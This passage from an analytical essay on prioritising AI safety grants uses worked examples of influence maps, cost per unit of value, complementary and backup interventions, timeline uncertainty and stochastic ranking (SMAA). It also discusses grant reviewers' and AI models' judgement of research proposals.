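For example, suppose a plan for an international agreement needs informative evaluations, workable verification, and governments that are willing to sign. The probabilities here are invented. Evaluations have an 80 percent chance of being good enough, verification has a 50 percent chance if evaluations are, and governments have a 20 percent chance of signing if both are in place. The plan therefore has an 8 percent chance of working. The table shows the effect of adding ten percentage points to each in turn:

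| Condition improved | New chance of that condition | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 90% | 9% |
| Verification | 60% | 9.6% |
| Willingness to sign | 30% | 12% |

If raising any of the three conditions by ten points costs the same, a funder should work on the governments. Improving evaluations adds the least because they are already mostly in place in this plan, even though they have the most outgoing arrows on the five-intervention map. The theory of victory requires all three conditions together, a form of interdependence that an influence matrix doesn't represent.

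The UK AI Security Institute's alignment researchers used similar reasoning when they sketched a complete argument for why an AI system trained through debates between models would be safe. The sketch let them see which steps still needed research. A step that looks minor can turn out to be essential because the argument fails without it.

People who use theories of victory usually want them to be plausible, actionable, and sustainable. The last requirement rules out some plans that look good in the short term. Control theory makes a similar distinction between reaching a state and staying in it. A 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe, which may sound tolerable, compounds to about 63 percent over a century. If a plan depends on inspectors staying alert forever, its proponents therefore have to explain who will keep paying them.

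A persuasive plan can also be wrong. A funder who believes in an international agreement may fund verification for years before learning that governments never intended to sign. Scenario planning is meant to guard against this by testing a strategy under different conditions. With two uncertainties, such as how soon human-level AI arrives and how hard it is to align, an analyst can draw a three-by-three grid and examine all nine cases. This can reveal how the uncertainties interact. For instance, faster progress seems bad if alignment is hard, but may not be if alignment is easy.

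The number of cases grows quickly as uncertainties combine. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would work under different paths of AI development, chose uncertainties that could combine in 486 ways. To keep the work manageable, they mostly examined one uncertainty at a time, which left out most of the effects of combining them. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, instead maps how 26 factors affect one another and the chance of catastrophe. An analyst can represent a strategy as a change to one of the factors on such a map. But the map takes a lot of work to build, and a funder would still need to know how much each change costs.

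### How good the judgement is

All these approaches rely on people who can tell a better proposal from a worse one. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had AI models pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared the picks with experts' labels. The best model matched the labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. For now, funders can't solve their shortage of staff by having AI models judge proposals.

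The human figure is more relevant to present practice. If the estimate is right, people match the experts' labels far more often than chance, which suggests that research judgement is more than personal taste. But they would disagree with the labels on about a quarter of the pairs. If the pairs were typical of the proposals a funder receives, that would correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.54. A funder could rely on such judgements to separate strong proposals from weak ones, but not the tenth-best from the eleventh. And agreement with the experts doesn't show that they are right about which research will reduce risk.

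In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 medical research applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike on average than ratings of different ones. This was a hard test because all 25 applications eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other.

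*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha 2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. Grants with peer-review scores one standard deviation worse received about 15 percent fewer citations, even after adjusting for the applicants' past records. Reviewers therefore seem able to judge a proposal's promise to some extent, though they can't make fine distinctions. AI safety may be harder to judge than medicine, since citations are a poor measure of whether a safety project reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

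Funders mostly review their past grants by telling stories about the successful ones. Berger's favourite examples include MATS, which began as a side project by students connected with Stanford. Coefficient Giving first gave it $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

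This is good evidence that a small early grant can have large effects. It is weaker evidence about how well Coefficient Giving chooses grants, because we would also need to know how many similar grants from 2019 failed. We also can't tell from the alumni figure how many of them MATS brought into the field. MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and the people it selects might well have found safety jobs anyway.

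Judgements about whole research areas are even more disputed. In the discussion thread *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Braun argues that jobs and funding favour unambitious research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability, an ambitious attempt to work out how AI models work internally, had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what the people working on it could have done instead. Others would strongly disagree, and there is no way to test what would have happened if those people had worked on something else.

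His objection does point to a kind of dependence that influence maps usually miss. Interpretability research can help evaluations through its findings, but it can also harm them when interpretability teams hire people who would otherwise have designed tests. A map with one positive arrow from interpretability to evaluations would show only the benefit.

### What present practice gets right and wrong

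The best argument for the current system is that grantmakers know things about a particular grant that no score for "researcher training" could include. An influence map gives good and bad training programmes the same position. Grantmakers see the budget, can judge the people who will do the work, and know whether a legislature is about to vote. They can also change the proposal, for instance by suggesting a hire or releasing the second half of the money only if the first half produces results.

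Grantmakers can also fund projects that don't exist yet. A panel drawing a map in 2019 would probably have left out a student project with five fellows. Even if the panel had ranked "researcher training" first, someone would still have had to find the students and decide that they could run a programme.

Outsiders can rarely see why one project won. The published table of Survival and Flourishing Fund grants gives amounts but no reasons, and Coefficient Giving's list stars some areas without comparing them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since frank comments could damage applicants and some policy work is sensitive. But if a funder supports training because it expects evaluators to be the bottleneck, without explaining its reasoning, outsiders can't point out that the bottleneck has moved. A written influence map would at least open that assumption to criticism.

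Mistakes can also spread because the system is small. By a rough estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, and they may direct more than $1 billion this year. They read much of the same material and talk to each other often. Tallinn contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as did staff of several organisations that his 2025 round had funded, including GovAI, SaferAI and Palisade Research. It was reasonable to include them, since the meeting would otherwise have missed a lot of expertise, but the overlap means that when the fund, the consensus document and an expert survey all favour evaluations, they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

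There are also too few grantmakers to investigate everything. Promising proposals sometimes wait for months or get rejected because nobody has time to examine them. Asking grantmakers to spend three days filling in a matrix would make this worse unless the matrix saved them more time later.

Funders rarely score their past judgements, which seems to be the easiest weakness to fix. Lightcone Commons gives funders access to evaluators' records so that they can learn whom to trust. But it pays evaluators 2 percent of the money funders allocate to them, which rewards persuading funders now, whatever the grants later achieve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders change from one round to the next, and the fund tells applicants that new people may see their work differently. Changing recommenders reduces any one person's power but makes it harder for anyone to build a long record.

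The S-Process is nevertheless unusually well suited to checking, because every curve is a numerical prediction of how useful a grant would be. In 2028, the fund could ask people who had not taken part to rate what the 2025 grantees achieved, without showing them the original curves. Comparing their ratings with the curves would show which recommenders had been right more often, and whether recommenders in general had tended to undervalue projects, such as training programmes, whose benefits mostly appear in other organisations' work.

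## From influence to the value of the next dollar

A recommender's curve puts a value on giving the next dollar to one applicant, but it doesn't include that dollar's effects on other people's projects. Funders can trace those effects with an influence map, but they still need the curve because the map has no prices. Combining the two takes only a little arithmetic.

### Dividing influence by cost

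For any intervention i,

value of the next dollar = (change in i per dollar) × Σⱼ (effect of i on outcome j × worth of outcome j)

The change per dollar is one unit of the intervention divided by its cost. The sum covers every outcome the funder cares about and includes effects along all paths. Worth is how much the funder values one more unit of an outcome, ideally measured as a reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

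Suppose a funder using the four-arrow map gives a worth of 1 to each of the disclosure law (D), release conditions (R) and international verification (V), and values researcher training (T) and evaluations (E) only for what they add to those three. Retention, r, applies to every arrow, including the first. One unit of evaluations is then worth 3r, because it reaches three outcomes in one step. One unit of training takes two steps to reach them and is worth 3r². The law is itself an outcome, so a unit of it is worth 1. The costs below are invented:

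| | T | E | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one unit | $1m | $4m | $2m |
| Worth of one unit at r = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Value per $1m at r = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Worth of one unit at r = 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Value per $1m at r = 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.225 | 0.50 |

At a retention of 0.5, evaluations have twice the influence of training, but training does twice as much good per dollar. At 0.3, the law does the most good per dollar. Training overtakes it at about 0.41, where 3r² equals 0.5. If the map includes the arrow from the law back to evaluations, the crossing point rises to 0.5, because the law's influence then includes the effect of the evaluations it brings about. Release conditions and verification have no prices here, but at a retention of 0.5 either would do more good per dollar than training if a unit cost less than about $1.33 million.

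The worths need as much thought as the costs. A funder might decide that publishing safety information is useful only if it leads to something else. The law's worth on the four-arrow map would then be zero. At a retention of 0.5, training would score 0.50, ahead of evaluations at 0.25, and the law would come last.

Like the formula for importance, tractability and neglectedness, this one isn't much affected by how people draw the categories, provided that the parts of a split outcome share its worth and each arrow has its own retention. It also doesn't matter whether a unit of training means ten graduates or a hundred, since the cost and the effect grow together. But workshop scores can't be used as inputs, because a score of 2 from training to evaluations can't be combined with a price until somebody says how much training it refers to.

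### Interventions that need each other

The sum assumes that each effect has a fixed size. Suppose that a dangerous model stays off the market only if an evaluation finds the danger and a release condition then blocks the model. The chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. If the release condition works 20 percent of the time, raising the evaluation's chance of finding the danger by 10 percentage points raises the chance of success by 2 points. If the release condition works 80 percent of the time, the same improvement adds 8 points. Better evaluations are four times as valuable in the second case, so no fixed arrow strength can be right for both.

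Economists call such things complements. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around them, naming it after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, a firm's expected output is

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where n is the number of tasks, qᵢ is the share of the product's value that survives the work of the person doing task i, and B is output per worker when everyone works perfectly. Improving one worker adds more when the others are good, so the firms with the best people in the other jobs will bid the most for a good person in the last one.

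Within a single chain, such as the plan for an international agreement, raising a probability by 0.1 does the most good at the weakest step. A funder choosing between chains does more good where everything else already works. For example, a skilled evaluation team would probably achieve more in a country whose regulator acts on test results than in one whose regulator doesn't.

Kremer also assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. If the same is true of evaluators, a training programme that doubles the number of average evaluators may add very little, while a smaller programme that produces a few excellent ones adds a lot.

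In a variant of the model, workers handle the product in sequence and can discard faulty pieces before more work goes into them. The best workers then go to the last stages, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, while he painted the face and hands. This result goes against the habit of looking for leverage at the start of a chain. In AI safety, a regulator who misreads a sound evaluation wastes both the evaluation and the training behind it.

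Kremer's evidence is broad patterns in wages and firms, and he concedes that each could have other causes. Where one failure spoils everything, his model still describes the work better than a sum of arrows does. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later theory of why some countries are so much richer than others, includes both complements and substitutes. In that model, a problem anywhere in a chain of complementary inputs can reduce output substantially, but where people can easily switch between goods, the most productive industries matter disproportionately. So a funder can justify looking for the weakest link if the interventions depend on one another, or backing the strongest performer if they can replace one another.

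### Interventions that back each other up

Many safety measures are closer to substitutes, since any one of them might stop an accident. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into prevention, response and resilience. A risk leads to extinction only if it gets past all three, so its probability is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone.

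Improving a layer of defence is less valuable when the layer it backs up is strong. Suppose that monitoring after release is the backup for release conditions. If release conditions let a dangerous model through 80 percent of the time, cutting the monitors' failure rate by 10 percentage points reduces the chance of disaster by 8 points. If they let it through 20 percent of the time, the same cut reduces it by only 2 points. News that release conditions have improved is therefore a reason to spend more on the evaluations they rely on and less on their backups. An influence map could show a positive arrow in both cases.

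As with any sequence of steps, the best factor to work on is the one that is cheapest to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a probability near 100 percent is usually a poor target. For example, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be a global one, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead of trying to keep a catastrophe from becoming global.

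The best split also depends on the size of the budget. Suppose the first halving costs $1 million for prevention, $3 million for response and $5 million for resilience, and each further halving of the same layer costs twice as much as the last. A funder who always buys the cheapest halving will spend the first $3 million on prevention, the next $3 million on response, another $4 million on prevention and the next $5 million on resilience. A small funder may therefore be right to back one layer, while a large one should usually pay for all three.

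This reasoning also gives the best argument for funding a hub. If better evaluations cut the failure rate of three layers by 20 percent each, the overall risk falls by 49 percent, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. But if every layer relies on the same flawed test, the layers may all fail together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out interactions between layers when they work out how to divide a budget, though they give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

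Real cases can mix both relationships. In one informal model of AI risk, success depends on three "pillars": technical alignment research, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination between developers. Success takes 100 points in total, so scores of 90, 5 and 5 would do as well as 33, 33 and 34. But each pillar needs some progress, because even an easy technical solution is useless if leading developers don't adopt it. A funder who accepts this model should first bring every pillar up to its minimum, then fund whichever one adds points at the lowest cost. Progress on one pillar can also change the cost of progress on another. For example, careful deployment decisions would become much easier if researchers could reliably read an AI system's intentions.

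### Benefits that arrive too late

A training grant may take years to affect a law, so its value depends on how long there is to act. Suppose that at a retention of 0.5, training takes three years to affect the three outcomes, while evaluations and the law take one. Each year there is some chance that the window closes, meaning that later work can no longer change what happens. The values per $1 million become:

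| Annual chance that the window closes | T | E | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Training ranks above the law as long as that chance is below about 18 percent a year. Above 29 percent, training ranks below evaluations as well.

Well-informed people disagree about which row is closest to the truth. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice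 as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

If they are right, slow chains lose much of their value. The annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028 would probably start after companies had automated their own research. Training would also be less valuable, because its graduates would arrive late and AI might be able to do much of their work. It might still be possible to influence the outcome after such AI arrives, but Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align it, and that using a misaligned system to improve itself would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

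Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want to know how regulators could make testing faster. On this view, people trained in 2027 could still shape how institutions adapt in 2030. They also call for a broad set of defences and consider resilience the most neglected. The five-intervention map has no resilience measures, so a funder who agrees with them would need to add some.

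They have some evidence against rapid automation of research, since expert reviewers rejected papers by frontier AI agents. But agents that fail at open-ended research today may soon succeed, and METR's estimate concerns progress that is already happening. A near-zero chance that the window closes within a year seems hard to justify. Other forecasters are just as divided. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers revised forecasts that range from a possible AI takeover within a year to superintelligence by 2030, along with many sceptics.

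A funder who is unsure of the annual chance should work out the value of each option under each figure, then average those values. Suppose it thinks 50 percent and 5 percent a year are equally likely to be right. If it averages the chances first, it gets 27.5 percent, and the law beats training by 0.36 to 0.29. If it averages the values instead, training gets 0.37 and the law 0.36, which is practically a tie. Training gains because it does most of its good if the window stays open.

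The forecasts can also change faster than a funder can complete a study. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. The November revision came less than three months later, based on an acceleration that had less than a 4 percent chance even under the forecasters' most aggressive model.

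The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. That may not hold, since AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and that OpenAI has joined it in calling for a slower pace. If a slowdown cut the annual chance of the window closing from 40 to 10 percent, the value of training would more than triple, while the value of the law would rise by half. Slowing AI development therefore complements every slow intervention, which a map that leaves out time would not show.

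### Ranking under random variation

Nobody knows the right retention, costs or dates, so a single ranking will look more certain than it is. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) is a family of methods for choosing among options when the inputs are uncertain. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced the original version, which finds the criterion weights that would make each option the best, rather than asking decision-makers for their weights and calculating the best option from them. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the method from first place to every rank.

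The calculation draws the uncertain inputs at random many times and ranks the options after each draw. *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) describes three results. The rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which an option takes a given place. The central weight vector is the typical set of weights that puts an option first. The confidence factor is how often the option would come first with those weights, given the uncertainty about how well the options perform. A low confidence factor for an attractive option is a reason to collect better data.

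Tervonen also used SMAA to test the robustness of other ranking methods, so a funder could apply it to influence maps:

1. At least two groups separately list interventions and outcomes and draw the arrows, without seeing any rankings.
2. The funder sets a worth for each outcome. People who have run similar programmes give ranges for unit costs, delays and retention.
3. Where interventions need each other or back each other up, an analyst replaces the separate arrows with a product of probabilities.
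4. A computer picks one of the maps at random, includes or leaves out each disputed arrow, draws the other inputs from their ranges, and calculates every intervention's value per dollar.
5. After about 10,000 draws, the analyst reports how often each intervention came first, its average value, and which inputs changed the winner.

With 10,000 draws, chance alone will rarely move a reported share by more than one percentage point.

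The small example needs no random draws, because it's possible to check every case. Let retention be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, let each of the three costs be half, equal to or double the figure used above, and either include or leave out the arrow from the law back to evaluations. Ignoring delay, that makes 216 equally likely cases. The table shows how often each intervention has the highest value per dollar:

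| Retention | T | E | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 72% | 7% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 9% | 19% |
| All cases | 44% | 10% | 46% |

The bottom row gives no clear winner, but the rows above it show what the choice depends on. Retention averages 0.65 in cases where training ranks first and 0.37 where the law does. Research into how much of training's benefit reaches the rules could help this funder most. Evaluations lead on direct influence but rank first in only one case in ten.

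The law comes first slightly more often than training across the 216 cases, but training is worth more on average, at 1.65 per $1 million compared with 1.15 for the law. This is because training wins by large amounts when retention is high and loses by only modest amounts when retention is low. A funder who wants the most good on average should choose training, while one who can't accept a high chance of achieving little might prefer the law.

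*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applied SMAA to rankings of countries, also describes a pairwise winning index, the probability that one option beats another. Training beats the law in 47 percent of the cases, and it is more honest to tell a grant committee that than to say the law ranked first.

These percentages depend on the ranges. Without the cases where retention is 0.2, training would win 58 percent of the time and the law 32 percent. Whoever sets the ends of a range can influence the winner, even though giving every value in the range the same chance may look neutral. A funder should therefore publish the ranges and let critics rerun the calculation with their own.

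The analysis also has to account for inputs that rise and fall together. Tervonen's test case was choosing lifts for a high-rise building. The analysis narrowed ten designs to four plausible ones and found that one of the four was clearly the best compromise. The performance measurements were highly correlated, and treating them as independent would have biased the results. In AI safety, higher salaries for evaluators would probably raise the cost of both training and evaluations, so drawing those two costs independently would exaggerate how much the relative value of training and evaluations varies.

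SMAA doesn't make the underlying map any more accurate. If every group leaves out evaluators' access to models, it will be missing from all 10,000 draws. According to IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, which covers tests of the method on the benefits and risks of three drugs, the ranked probabilities are simple to interpret but take more mathematical and computing knowledge to produce. A safety funder would also be working mostly from guesses, whereas a drug assessor has clinical data.

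### What a map is worth

A panel of 12 people who spend three days on a matrix takes 36 working days. At an assumed $1,000 a day, two such panels cost $72,000. That is about 0.2 percent of the $34 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, but 29 percent of a $250,000 grant like the first one to MATS. Someone deciding on a single small grant would do better to call a few evaluation teams.

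Learning the retention helps only if it changes the funder's choice. In the 216 cases, a funder who doesn't know the retention does best by choosing training, with an average value of 1.65 per $1 million. A funder who could learn it before choosing would switch to the law if it were 0.2 or 0.4, which would raise the average by about 9 percent, to 1.80. That knowledge would be worth up to about $850,000 to a funder with $10 million, and up to about $8,500 to one with $100,000.

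But a panel can't supply that knowledge by filling in a matrix, because the scores contain no evidence about retention. Much of the money might be better spent finding out how many evaluations teams have dropped for lack of staff, and how often regulators changed a rule because of a test result. A rough map would be enough to show that these are the right questions.

Delay may lose more value than the panels cost. Arcade and colleagues estimated that a full structural analysis would take three to six months. If the window has a 40 percent chance of closing each year, delaying a grant by three months loses about 12 percent of its value, which is more than the 9 percent that perfect knowledge of retention would add. At 5 percent a year, the same delay loses about 1 percent. A funder who agrees with Lifland and colleagues should therefore spend a day or two on a rough map and make urgent grants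 in the meantime, while one who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues can commission the full study if the budget is large enough.
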